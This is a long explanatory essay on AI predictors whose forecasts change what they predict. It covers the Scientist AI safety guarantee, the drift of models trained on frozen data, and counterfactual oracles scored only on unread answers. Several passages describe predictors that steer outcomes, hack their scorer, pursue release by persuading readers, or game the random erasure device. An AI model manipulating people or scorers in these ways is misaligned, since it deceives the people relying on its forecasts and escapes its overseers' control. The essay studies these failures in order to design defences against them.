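Part of their reply assumes unlimited computation. The target P_n covers questions about the predictor's own published answers as well as questions about the past. A predictor that chose its answers for their effect would differ from P_n on some of these questions, so J would be above zero and training would not be finished. They present this as a fallback result. It needs no assumption about C_bad, but it does require the predictor to reach its target and the scaffold to be safe when it relies on P_n itself.

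No record from before deployment shows how people react to this particular predictor, so nobody can look up what effect its answers would have. The paper therefore requires every future event to work by a mechanism that already operates somewhere in the past. For example, depositors who read a machine's forecast would have to respond by the same laws as depositors who once read a worrying newspaper story. Fornasiere and colleagues plan to ask the predictor, during training, what would happen if it gave one answer or another, and they call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem.

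For a predictor that has not reached its target, the reply is the argument from rarity, which looks weakest here. The chatbot calculation treats 10,000 mistakes as separate accidents, but a network does not learn its answers one at a time. A network that had learned the single rule "give the answer that will score best" would make all the corresponding mistakes together, each consistent with the others. The predictor is stateless by design, so it carries no memory from one question to the next, but it needs no memory to apply a fixed rule consistently. The theorem would still be true in this case, but C_bad or R_shell would be large. Whether training favours such a rule is an empirical question, and the paper reports no measurements.

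The design has another defence, a component called the explainer, which proposes statements that might account for an answer. The predictor assigns each statement a probability, and these probabilities feed into the final answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that a network with a hidden aim would either reveal it in these explanations or give inconsistent probabilities, which J penalises. They acknowledge that a network could hold information that it never puts into words, and that they have only partly solved this problem.

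The rarity argument also doesn't cover all steering, because it applies only to harms that need many coordinated mistakes or very large ones. To cause a bank run, the scaffold only has to release one forecast of 99%, which could happen if the predictor badly underestimated the harm on a question or two. And the theorem covers only the event H. A predictor that nudged mask sales towards whatever is easiest to forecast would not be dangerous by this definition, so the bound does not rule it out.

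### Can it pick up goals from the people in its data?

People write to persuade, bargain and get their way. A model that learns to continue human text learns to write as someone with those aims would, and Fornasiere and colleagues note that such a model often behaves like an agent simply by imitating agents. Text from before deployment contains as much of this writing as later text, so training only on the earlier text does not help prevent the imitation.

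Rewriting the data is meant to deal with this problem. If a character in a novel says that she will never let anyone lock her up, the rewritten data records that a character in this novel said so. The predictor has to explain why the sentence appears there, and training doesn't require it to speak in her voice. Whenever a record reports a claim, the explainer must also include the question of whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be favored as explanations, because one fact about a chemical can account for reports by many authors, while a separate reason for each report would make the description much longer. They also start the network from random weights instead of from an existing language model.

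This rewriting is a plausible way to reduce imitation, but it depends on several untested assumptions. The paper lists what the rewriting must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. Outside science and mathematics, most records will be reports of what somebody said, so the predictor must learn to answer plain factual questions in fields where its training data contained few plain facts. The paper assumes it will, and suggests testing this by asking the same question in paraphrase, in translation, and both as a fact and as a report of what somebody said.

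The finished predictor also keeps the ability to imitate. The paper claims that anyone could recover ordinary next-word prediction from it by asking the right questions, and presents this as an advantage because it means the design loses no information. Fornasiere and colleagues would bar users from asking what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. Applied strictly, that rule would also bar many useful forecasts, including any about what depositors will do.

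A subtler risk comes from the target, P_n, which might give weight to an explanation in which a hidden schemer produced much of the data. Bengio and colleagues reply that containing a model of a schemer does not make the predictor a schemer. Such an explanation would also turn up when people asked the predictor to account for its data, and it would raise the estimated risk of harm, so the scaffold would withhold more answers. This reply is convincing if the explanation specifies the schemer's harmful acts, but weaker if the explanation fits the past perfectly and is vague about what comes next.

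### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes. The paper measures danger by P_n, so if the data and prior give no hint of a hazard, a predictor that misses it counts as safe. The paper recommends wide safety margins and abstaining when uncertainty is high. Abstaining helps only where doing nothing is safe, which may not be true for a doctor deciding whether to operate. The paper also notes that many releases, each acceptable on its own, might together pose an unacceptable risk, and that someone must check this for each system.

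*Realizability* is the condition that a correct causal model is among those the predictor can consider. The essay *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the guarantee and this condition depend on each other circularly, because establishing that the world model is adequate requires the kind of check the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. The essay mainly criticizes an earlier paper by Bengio's group about a bound on harm, but the objection also applies to the 2026 theorem, which uses the same kind of posterior to assess danger. Bengio and colleagues support the condition by noting that natural language, mathematics and code of any length can express every known scientific model. This makes it likely that the range includes a correct model, but they say their theorems do not settle whether a finite data set gives that model enough weight.

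A biased prior is a more direct threat, because consequence-invariance is defined relative to P_0. A footnote to the marker example considers a prior that is already certain the published forecasts will take one particular self-consistent form. The predictor that publishes those forecasts would then equal P_n and pass the test automatically. If the prior were certain of forecasts that steer the marker to 10, the steering predictor would count as the honest one. The authors therefore ask for a broad, neutral prior and for data that nobody has selected to produce a particular effect. They think such selection would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they exclude deliberate attempts from their analysis.

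The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that it means the AI won't do harm of its own accord, but that bad people could still use it for harm. People can also turn a predictor into something that acts. A comment on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the group's 2025 paper, gives the example of a system that only classifies chess moves by quality. It becomes a chess player as soon as someone uses its classifications to choose moves, so the commenter doubts that calling a system non-agentic tells us much. Bengio would accept that a predictor can be made into an agent, since in the interview he describes building one by asking the predictor how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal safely. The July paper leaves the safety of agents built this way to later work. The comment is a fair warning about the label, but it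 doesn't undermine the training condition, which concerns whether the effects of answers ever entered the training signal.

The theorem also covers only one predictor at a time. Whether its protection holds when several interact is left for future study, but the project's plans already involve more than one. Fornasiere and colleagues propose that a second copy of the system screen the questions users ask the first. Two copies trained on the same data could share a blind spot, and the second would then approve questions it should block.

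### Tests that remain to be done

The July paper contains no experiments, but it describes how one could try to refute the bound. Researchers would train many networks from different random starts, group those with similar error, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in a group would disprove the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it, because a search can miss rare cases. Researchers could also check whether anything visible to the training software, such as the size of the updates, predicts which networks are dangerous. If something did, training might be able to concentrate on the dangerous networks, and C_bad could be large.

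In his April interview with Wiblin, Bengio expected another year or two of engineering work. LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale. No known experiment has tested the design since the paper appeared. Retraining an existing language model on rewritten data with the new objective would be cheaper than training one from scratch. Bengio and colleagues suggest this as a source of evidence on the design's accuracy and safety, though the retrained model would start with the habits of imitation that their full design tries to avoid.

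## How quickly does a predictor trained on frozen data go out of date?

Frozen data describe the world up to the day the developers close the data set. Suppose an epidemic reaches the mask agency's city after that day, and sales on a day without a forecast rise from 10,000 to 20,000. Shoppers react to forecasts as before, so sales in thousands are now y = 20 + 0.5p. The frozen predictor still predicts 10, the agency publishes that figure, and the shops sell 25. The forecast is off by 15. Drift error accounts for 10 of this, and arises because the world has changed since the developers collected the training data. The other 5 is the own-effect error that the same forecast had before the epidemic.

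Knowing more about shoppers removes only the smaller part of the error. A predictor that had learned how they react would publish the old self-consistent forecast of 20. Sales would then be 30, and the remaining error of 10 would come entirely from drift. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could teach a frozen predictor about such reactions by staging small cases in which a published prediction changes an outcome, then adding the results to the training data. But staged cases could not have taught the predictor about an epidemic that had not begun.

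The two errors can also cancel. If underlying demand had instead fallen from 10 to 5, the forecast of 10 would have produced sales of exactly 10. The agency would see no error, even though the forecast was twice the underlying demand. According to *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), ordinary software for detecting drift also cannot distinguish changes that predictions caused from changes that would have happened anyway. The paper introduces a detector for changes caused by predictions, but the three data sets in its final demonstration contained effects that the researchers had added themselves.

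Tests of language models mostly avoid this confusion because nobody acts on a model's answers to test questions. The answers cannot change the events they predict, so any error that grows with time comes from drift.

### How old is a model when people start using it?

A frozen predictor is out of date on its first day because developers need time to train and test it. Today's commercial models give a rough idea of the delay. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 8 September as its launch date on Amazon's cloud service. The dates for the Claude models below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Models overview*, with the release months of the last two from Anthropic (2026).

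| Model | Knowledge ends | Released | Age at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 (Amazon) | just over 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | about 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | about 4 months |

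Models then stay in use for a long time. Amazon will support GPT-6 Astra until at least September 2027, when the model's knowledge will be more than 16 months old. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose knowledge ends in February 2025, was still Anthropic's newest small model in September 2026.

The published cutoff dates may also make models look more up to date than they are. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated cutoffs by testing models on dated events, and found that developers' declared dates can differ from the measured ones by months or years. A single model can have several partial cutoffs, because developers add knowledge at different stages of training.

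### How far does accuracy fall after the cutoff?

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, tracked the decline in forecasting accuracy on news from January 2020 to December 2024. For each day, they automatically selected six articles and had a language model turn them into forecasting questions that nobody could have answered before publication. This produced 16,783 yes-or-no questions and 14,727 with four options. Eight models, released between 2022 and 2024, answered from memory. From the start of the period to the end, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on the yes-or-no questions, which is about chance, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on the four-option questions, where chance is 25%. The researchers counted refusals to predict as wrong answers, which lowered the scores further.

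These averages combine questions a model could answer from memory with questions it had to forecast. GPT-4's knowledge ended in April 2023, so its training data could have included the answers for 2022, but it had to forecast those for 2024. It answered 67% of the four-option questions correctly for 2022, 56% for 2023 and 52% for 2024. Even a predictor with up-to-date training data would have to forecast future events, so the drop at the cutoff overstates how much accuracy is lost by freezing the data.

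Comparing only years after the cutoff gives a cleaner measure. GPT-3.5's knowledge ended in September 2021. On yes-or-no questions it scored 59.4% for 2022, 57.1% for 2023 and 56.1% for 2024, a loss of about 3 points in two years. On four-option questions it lost about 1 point. That decline is slow, but GPT-3.5 was a weak forecaster to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Stronger models may decline faster. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of how models handle changing statutes, cites earlier experiments in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on questions about the future.

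Researchers would like to test forecasting on past events by telling a model to ignore what it knows. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 477 questions and nine models. The instruction left a 52% gap in performance between models that pretended not to know an answer and models that did not know it. Models trained to reason at length were worse at pretending. Only questions that resolve after a model's training cutoff are a fair test, and *ForecastBench* (2024) uses questions with no answer yet. It collects them daily from nine sources, including prediction markets, and its first set had 1,000. This prevents leaks, but a model's score depends on its skill as well as its age, so the score alone does not measure drift.

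Knowledge also becomes sparser before the cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy on current medical guidelines fell roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. This is probably because people have had less time to cite and discuss recent guidelines, so training text contains less about them. Dai and colleagues found that every model's performance on news declined faster from around September 2021, even for models with much later cutoffs. They suspect that training data contains too much text from before that date, and that more websites have since blocked web crawlers. By contrast, *TiEBe* (2025) found fairly stable recall of world events from 2015 to 2022 and a marked drop for 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' cutoffs.

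Some tests find no decline. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to write questions from scientific preprints, tested eight leading models on them, and found no drop in accuracy after the training cutoff over a 26-month span. It then used a model to reword programming problems and Wikipedia questions on which accuracy had declined, without changing the solutions, and the decline disappeared. Some of the apparent decline in other studies may therefore come from models having seen older questions in their original wording.

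Scores can rise with time. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), two GPT-5.6 models did worse on later material when predicting which papers a scientific article cites, but better on later news. But the news questions come from a collection last updated in 2021, so the rise is not evidence of how well the models predict events after the cutoff.

### What goes out of date first?

Knowledge can become incomplete or false. In mathematics and physics, a frozen predictor will miss discoveries made after its cutoff, but the theorems and correct physical laws it has learned stay true.

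A predictor trained on frozen data goes out of date as prices, officeholders, software and public opinion change. Dai and colleagues include questions about the price of a new phone and about which New York Mets player would go on the injured list before a particular game. The most recent weeks of news matter most for these questions. Software can change almost as fast. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5 and lists three changes that break programs written for the older model. Public opinion can shift overnight after a scandal, which makes earlier polls obsolete.

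Law and medicine fall in between, because legislatures amend statutes and new trials overturn treatments. *Asking For An Old Friend* reports that eight models did much worse on medical questions that called for up-to-date verdicts. They often gave the outdated answer, which appeared many times in the older literature in their training data.

How much old data harms a predictor's accuracy depends on whether the predictor accounts for the data's age. Suppose a quarter of government ministers leave office each year. Two years after the cutoff, about 56% (0.75 × 0.75) of the ministers serving at the cutoff are still in office.

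| Answer to "Is this person still minister?" | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 100%, from the old list | 0.44 |
| 56%, from the old list and the rate of turnover | 0.25 |
| Correct, from a current list | 0 |

A well-calibrated frozen predictor therefore becomes less certain about the present as time passes, which is much better than becoming confidently wrong. The Scientist AI could do this, because it could learn from its dated records how long ministers stay in office. Ordinary language models often don't, and may name a past office-holder as the current one. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for this mistake by checking models' answers against dated lists of office-holders. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, was trained on data up to September 2022 and checked against a list from April 2026.

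Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, give some evidence that false memories harm forecasts more than missing ones. They tested four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each forecast, they checked how well the model remembered the outcomes of the ten most similar past questions. A model's squared error was about 0.20 higher when it confidently misremembered all ten than when it remembered the outcomes with some details wrong. The error was only about 0.07 higher when it remembered none. The 0.20 difference is large, since answering 50% to every question gives a squared error of 0.25. However, the study was observational, and a subject that is hard to remember may also be hard to forecast. Many of the questions had no outcome yet, so the study compared those forecasts with the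 market's price.

### Do the causes stay the same?

The Scientist AI relies on an assumption by Bengio and colleagues that every future event works by a mechanism that already operated at some point in the past. A mechanism here is the rule that determines one variable from its causes. New data may change the predictor's beliefs about which rule is correct, but the rule itself doesn't change. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the laws of physics, which apply throughout time and space.

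Drift error can be large even when the assumption of fixed mechanisms holds, because the frozen predictor doesn't know the city's current state. Suppose mask sales have always followed the number of infections by a fixed rule. The epidemic then raises infections, and sales double. The predictor knows the rule perfectly, but it misses the increase in sales because it has no current infection count.

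The problem is worse when the rule itself changes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) classifies drift by its causal origin and simulates each type. The epidemic is a change in an outside input. A law that makes everyone wear a mask changes the rule that produces sales, because people now buy masks however few infections there are. A new variant that spreads in warm weather changes an earlier rule, the one that links infections to the season. Barboza also includes changes in confounders, hidden causes that affect several variables at once, such as a holiday that alters both travel and shopping. In the simulations, drift with different origins had different effects on the data and on predictions, so a forecaster who sees only that accuracy has dropped doesn't yet know what to fix.

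Even a predictor retrained on fresh data can be wrong if it assumes a constant failure rate when the rate has changed. The earlier example of weak banks allowed only two models, with failure rates of 20% and 50%. After ten banks and two failures, the target for the next bank was 24%. Suppose interest rates then jump and eight of the next ten banks fail. If the developers retrain on all twenty records, the 50% model has a probability of 99%, and the target is about 50%. This is because the predictor must fit both groups with one failure rate, and ten of the twenty banks failed. But the recent record suggests that the next bank's risk is closer to 80%. The model needs to include interest rates as a cause of failure, so that one fixed rule can predict low risk when interest rates are low and high risk when they are high.

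Bengio and colleagues can answer that a rich enough class of causal models contains such a rule. If a government introduces deposit insurance, depositors may stop running from banks, but other countries introduced it earlier, so the mechanism has a precedent. This answer works for many changes, but it is harder to apply when the precedent is remote or unrecorded, and a country's first encounter with some new technology may have no close precedent at all. One can always appeal to physics, where the requirement is safest because the rules surely don't change, but no predictor can work out mask sales from the motion of atoms. The requirement is most doubtful at the level of shoppers and depositors, which is the level useful for forecasting.

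People's reactions to the predictor are also a mechanism that can change. If shoppers come to trust the agency and the strength of their reaction rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the frozen forecast of 10 leads to sales of 20 + 8 = 28. Drift error is still 10, but own-effect error grows from 5 to 8. A predictor that had learned the old reaction from staged cases would now correct by the wrong amount.

### How much does reading recent documents help?

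Developers can give a frozen model recent documents along with each question, usually chosen by search software. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, the software chose the five most relevant news articles, cut each to 512 words, and never used one from the day the question resolved or later. The researchers also ended the archive at various earlier dates, which shows how much newer information helps the same model.

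The yes-or-no accuracy of Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B improved as the archive's last date moved closer to the event, and dropped noticeably as soon as the archive ended. Meta's Llama-3-8B gained significantly from an archive that ran past the model's March 2023 cutoff. With an archive that stopped before that cutoff, it sometimes did worse than with no articles, so old documents can reduce the accuracy of a model trained on newer information. Mixtral also refused fewer questions with articles (3–15%) than without them (14–28%).

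The researchers then gave the models the article each question came from. Accuracy approached 90%, compared with about 51% to 52% at the end of 2024 for models answering from memory. A real forecaster could never have that article, because it appears only after the event, so this result is an upper limit on the accuracy that retrieval could recover. A forecaster with the previous day's news will score lower.

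Most models still did worse on later articles even when given the text containing the answer, and the decline persisted in every version of the archive test. Dai and colleagues conclude that a model's internal picture of the world becomes outdated too, and that developers need to keep training it. Some of the decline may simply be because the models could use both the article and their memory of the event on older questions, but only the article on newer ones.

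Retrieval also helps more on some questions than on others. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested several families of models on events after their training cutoffs and found that accuracy varied greatly with the subject and wording of the question. Adding news articles changed both the models' beliefs and the kinds of mistakes they made.

In principle, the Scientist AI could get the full benefit of new documents without retraining if they were included in the question. Its target is P_0(y | x, D_n), where x is whatever the questioner supplies, and under Bayes' rule a record has the same effect in x as in D_n. If the question includes the ten newer banks, the target moves from 24% to about 50%, as it does after retraining, with the same mistake about interest rates. A real network only approximates this target, and the results with news articles suggest that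 in practice reading new documents works less well than training on them. The design's rule about recording sources would apply to these documents too.

Commercial developers already patch frozen models this way by hand. Willison (2026) reproduces a notice telling Claude that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July, and that Claude knows of this only from the notice. Such notices cover only the few events that somebody wrote down. Search covers far more events, but documents written after deployment may reflect the predictor's published answers, so retrieval can bring back the predictor's influence even though its training data stay frozen.

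## How can a predictor be scored only on answers nobody read?

A predictor trained on frozen data goes out of date because its training includes nothing that happens after deployment. The counterfactual oracle can keep learning from new events because its developers score it only on answers that they hid from everyone. AI safety researchers usually call an AI that only answers questions an "oracle".

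Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a design that is safe but useless. Software switches the predictor off after each answer, before anyone reads it, and never gives a reward, so the predictor would gain nothing from either a manipulative answer or an accurate one. They then add a reward for accuracy, which the predictor can get only on the rare occasions when nobody will ever read its answer.

### One morning at the mask agency

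Suppose the mask agency uses such a predictor and hides one answer in ten, chosen at random. Each morning goes like this:

1. The agency asks how many masks the shops will sell today, and the predictor gives an answer, o.
2. A random device decides whether anyone will read the answer. E is the event that nobody will, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.
3. If E does not happen, the software ends the predictor's run with a reward of zero. Only then does the agency read the answer and publish it.
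4. If E happens, the answer goes to an automatic scorer, and the shops open without a forecast. In the evening the scorer looks up the day's sales, F, in a source that the developers chose beforehand, and gives the predictor the reward S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

In one line, the reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not.

The predictor must not know in advance whether a given day's answer will be read or scored. If it knew that people would read its answer, every answer would earn zero, and it would gain nothing by being accurate. Since it can't tell, it gives people the same answer it would have given the scorer.

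Armstrong and O'Rourke make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The predictor may be arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it, after which it could collect the highest possible reward. A predictor rewarded for published answers would choose that one. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing from it, because when people read the answer, the predictor's run has already ended with a reward of zero. On a hidden day, the answer reaches only the scorer, which treats it as a bad estimate of mask sales.

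This reasoning assumes that the predictor cannot manipulate the scorer and that it pursues only the reward for the current question. A commenter in the online discussion *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same manipulative message, so that somebody eventually reads it and the oracle gets its reward. Another commenter replied that the oracle's run ends before that person reads the message, so an oracle with no interest in later runs gains nothing.

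### Why the best answer ignores the readers

In the formulas below, E in front of a bracket stands for an average, and E alone for the unread event. The average reward for an answer o is

P(E) · E(S(F, o) | E) + (1 − P(E)) · 0.

The second part is zero for every answer, so only the first matters. On a hidden day nobody has read o, so o can't affect sales, and E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o. The proof about proper scoring rules that failed for published answers therefore works again, and the average score on hidden days is highest when

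o = E(F | E),

the average outcome when nobody reads the answer. The factor P(E) makes all the rewards smaller but does not change which is largest.

To see how this changes the best answer, suppose that without a forecast the shops sell 8,000 or 12,000 masks with equal chance. As before, a published forecast adds half its value to sales. The score is the negative of the squared error.

| Answer (thousands) | Average reward if the agency publishes and scores every answer | Average reward if it scores only the hidden tenth |
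|---|---|---|
| 10 | −29 | −0.4 |
| 15 | −10.25 | −2.9 |
| 20 | −4 | −10.4 |

A predictor scored on published answers does best with 20, the self-consistent forecast. The counterfactual oracle does best with 10.

The counterfactual oracle's question always has exactly one answer, even when there are several self-consistent forecasts or none. For the newspaper's bank the answer is 20%, so there is no need to choose between the calm year and the run. In the city that rations masks whenever the forecast exceeds 12, no published forecast can be right, but the counterfactual oracle's answer is 15. If that answer were published, the city would ration masks and the shops would sell 8.

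### What it can be asked

The automatic scorer limits which questions are useful to ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example "will this medical treatment work". The answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when nobody reads the prediction. If they tested it only after reading a favourable prediction, the scorer would have no result to check the unread answers against.

One hidden episode can cover many questions. With m questions the reward is

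R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + … + S(F_m, o_m)),

so the mask agency could ask about forty shops at once and collect forty scores from a single day without a forecast. The agency can also ask which outcome is most likely, and how likely it is. Suppose it asks which brand of mask will sell best, and three brands have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. The predictor names a brand and gives a probability o, and F is 1 if that brand wins and 0 otherwise. For such questions Armstrong and O'Rourke require the curve g in their general scoring recipe to be increasing. With g(o) = o², an honest predictor expects a score of 0.25 for naming the first brand, 0.09 for the second and 0.04 for the third, so it names the likeliest.

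The requirement matters because plain negative squared error would fail here. Under that rule an honest predictor expects scores of −0.25, −0.21 and −0.16, so it would name the brand least likely to win, because it can predict that brand's loss most confidently. For a single fixed question the two rules lead to the same answer, since they differ only by F², which a hidden answer cannot change. When the predictor also picks the brand, its choice affects F².

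### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a toy problem. A neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of its unread value plus 60% of the forecast.

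If the network publishes 6 for the company that would earn 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A self-consistent forecast p must satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, so p = 4.2 / 0.4 = 10.5. The table adds two larger companies, worked out the same way.

| Profit if nobody reads the forecast | Profit if the network publishes that figure | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 19.5 | 26.25 |
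| 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

The network learned only from unread episodes. Its mean squared error on those fell to zero, but its error on read episodes did not. According to the formula, a perfectly trained network is off by 30% of each company's unread profit on read episodes, which gives a mean squared error of 19.1 if the questions cover all the companies equally. More training can't reduce this error, because the network already predicts unread profits correctly.

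The experiment shows the gap in accuracy between read and unread answers, but it does not test whether the design prevents manipulation. The network learned by small corrections towards recorded profits and could not search for an answer with a useful effect. If it had been trained on published outcomes instead, its answer would probably have moved from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and on towards 10.5.

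### Four predictors on one problem

Armstrong later simulated a problem that did include a way to cheat, and compared four predictors on it. At each step a predictor publishes a number x between −5 and 5. The outcome is random, and its average depends on x:

- 2x + 2 if x is at most −1;
- x + 1 if x is between −1 and 1;
- −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 if x is at least 1.

This makes −2 and 4 self-consistent. The random variation also depends on x, the published number. Its standard deviation is 0 when x is at most −2.5, 1 when x is between −2.5 and 1, and equal to x when x is above 1, so the outcome becomes harder to predict as x rises. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 where the error is zero, to represent an answer that hacks the scoring or tricks a person. Each predictor ran for 10,000 steps.

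| Predictor | How it chooses | Where it ends up | Average squared error when people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its influence | Average of all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 at 4, 9 at −5 |
| Low-bandwidth | Best-scoring of 11 whole numbers | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | Best-scoring of 101 numbers, in steps of 0.1 | 2.5, the cheat | 0 |
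| Counterfactual | Average of past outcomes on unread steps | 1 | 2 |

The unaware predictor starts from a random number. If it starts above −2, outcomes tend to exceed its answer and pull it up to 4. If it starts below −2, they pull it down to the limit of −5. About 30% of the starting points lie below −2, which matches the share of runs that ended at −5. Although the predictor doesn't exploit its influence on outcomes, it predicts much worse at both endpoints than it did early in training.

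The other design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, the low-bandwidth predictor, can give only answers from a short list that people consider safe. Both it and the high-bandwidth predictor tried their answers in turn for 1,000 steps, then kept whichever had scored best. The low-bandwidth predictor chose −2 and −3 about equally often. Answering −2 is self-consistent, but the outcome varies randomly, while answering −3 always leads to exactly −4. Both have an average squared error of 1, so the choice depended on luck during the trial period. The predictor avoided the cheat, 2.5, only because its list contained only whole numbers. With a finer list, the same method found the cheat at once.

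At each step, the counterfactual predictor's answer had a one-in-ten chance of staying hidden, in which case the simulation set the published number to 0. The outcome at 0 averages 1, and the predictor quickly settled on 1. It gained nothing from the cheat of answering 2.5, which works only if people read the answer. When people do read the answer 1, outcomes average 2. Adding the random variation gives the squared error of 2 in the table, which I calculated from Armstrong's formulas and is not a reported result. That is far lower than the unaware predictor's 16 or 9, although neither predictor aims at a self-consistent answer. The advantage depends on the curve Armstrong chose, in which the stable self-consistent answer is also very noisy. In the mask city, the self-consistent forecast brings no extra noise, and the counterfactual answer has the larger error.

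### A reward of zero, or no training at all

The formula for R gives a reward of zero to every episode in which someone read the answer. Developers could instead leave those episodes out of training. The two methods are equivalent for a predictor that already knows the average reward for each answer, because a reward that is zero for every answer doesn't favour any of them.

A predictor that learns by trial and error could settle on an answer that was never checked. When the score is the negative of the squared error, the best possible score is zero, and each read day gives that score to whatever the predictor answered. Suppose the predictor tries each possible answer on ten days, then picks the one with the highest average reward. If each day has a one in ten chance of being hidden, there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none of an answer's ten days was hidden. Its average is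 then exactly zero, which beats the accurate answer's average if that answer was checked even once. With enough trials, the averages approach the −0.4 and −10.4 in the table above and the error corrects itself, but this can take a very long time if hidden days are rare.

The direction of the mistake depends on the scale of the score. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, a score of zero makes an untested answer look better than a wrong one but worse than a right one. Skipping the read episodes removes this arbitrary effect, because the predictor then compares answers only on days when the scorer checked them. In gradient descent, a read episode with a loss of zero produces no correction, so setting the loss to zero is nearly the same as skipping the episode.

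The two methods also differ if the predictor could influence the random device. With zeros, the objective is to maximize P(E) · E(S | E). If scores are negative, the predictor could gain by making hidden days rarer, because it scores zero on days when people read the answer. With skipping, the objective is to maximize E(S | E), so making hidden days rarer no longer helps, but the predictor could still gain by arranging for the hidden days to be the easy ones. Both methods therefore need a random device that the predictor can't affect.

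### Arrows and twin worlds

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) draw the design as a diagram, which makes it easier to see why the design removes the motive to steer. The diagram marks the agent's decisions and rewards and uses arrows to show what causes what. The researchers prove that, once they have removed any information that is no use to the agent, the agent can have an incentive to influence an event only if a chain of arrows leads from that event to its reward. In an ordinary question-answering system, the answer affects the state of the world, which affects the reward, so the system has both a reason and a way to change the world.

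Everitt and colleagues describe the counterfactual oracle as a biased coin flip between two modes. In read mode the reward is always zero, which removes the arrows leading to the reward in the causal diagram. In reward mode people never see the answer, which removes the arrow from the answer to the world. The system in reward mode would still gain if the world changed in its favour, but its answer cannot cause that change. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a perfectly rational agent that reasons about what its decisions cause, and real systems may not reason this way.

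*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the same goal without a coin flip. Its diagram has two copies of the world, an arrangement statisticians call a twin network. People read the answer only in the actual copy, and the reward depends only on the other one. No arrow leads from the actual world to the reward, so the predictor has no incentive to influence the actual world. Nobody can observe both copies of the same day, but the coin flip provides a way to train for this goal, because the random tenth of days when nobody reads the answer shows what the unread world is like on average.

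### Prediction without a reward

The design doesn't need a reward, and Armstrong also described a version for a system that predicts the next item in a sequence. Its record contains past predictions and outcomes, with a special marker just before each prediction that nobody saw. To get a new forecast, the developers add the marker to the end of the record and ask for the most likely next outcome. If the prediction doesn't leak, the outcome doesn't depend on it, so the system doesn't have to account for how its prediction would change the outcome.

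The same system can also show how strongly a forecast would affect events. If it is asked about mask sales with the marker, it should answer 10,000. Without the marker, it should look for a self-consistent answer, which is 20,000. The difference of 10,000 masks is the effect of publishing the self-consistent forecast.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests using a true random number generator, which even a deceptive system could not influence, to decide whether a predictor's output is ignored. The developers would ask a predictive model about a world in which the generator had produced the number that means "ignore the predictor's output". The proposal also requires that this world contain no other AI predictors, or that people there ignore them. The paper warns that details of the set-up could still leave some incentive to manipulate the world.

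The essay *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains the design in terms of ordinary supervised learning, which means training on questions paired with correct answers. The developers randomly select some of the questions that come in after deployment, let the correct answers arise without the predictor's influence, and train on those pairs. An "erasure" is then the selection of a question for training, and the read episodes are the questions that the developers didn't select. On this account, the only unusual feature is that nobody sees the predictor's answer to a training question until the outcome is known.

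The random sample can also keep the training data representative. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains this for a similar scheme, in which people label a small random share of the cases a system handles, choosing them only after the system has responded. If the system can't predict the choice, the cases used for training don't differ systematically from the rest, so a system that does well on one kind should do well on the other. This deals with much of the drift in the previous section. When an epidemic doubles the demand for masks, demand doubles on hidden days too, so the predictor will learn to answer 20 where a frozen one would keep answering 10. How fast it learns depends on how many answers the agency withholds.

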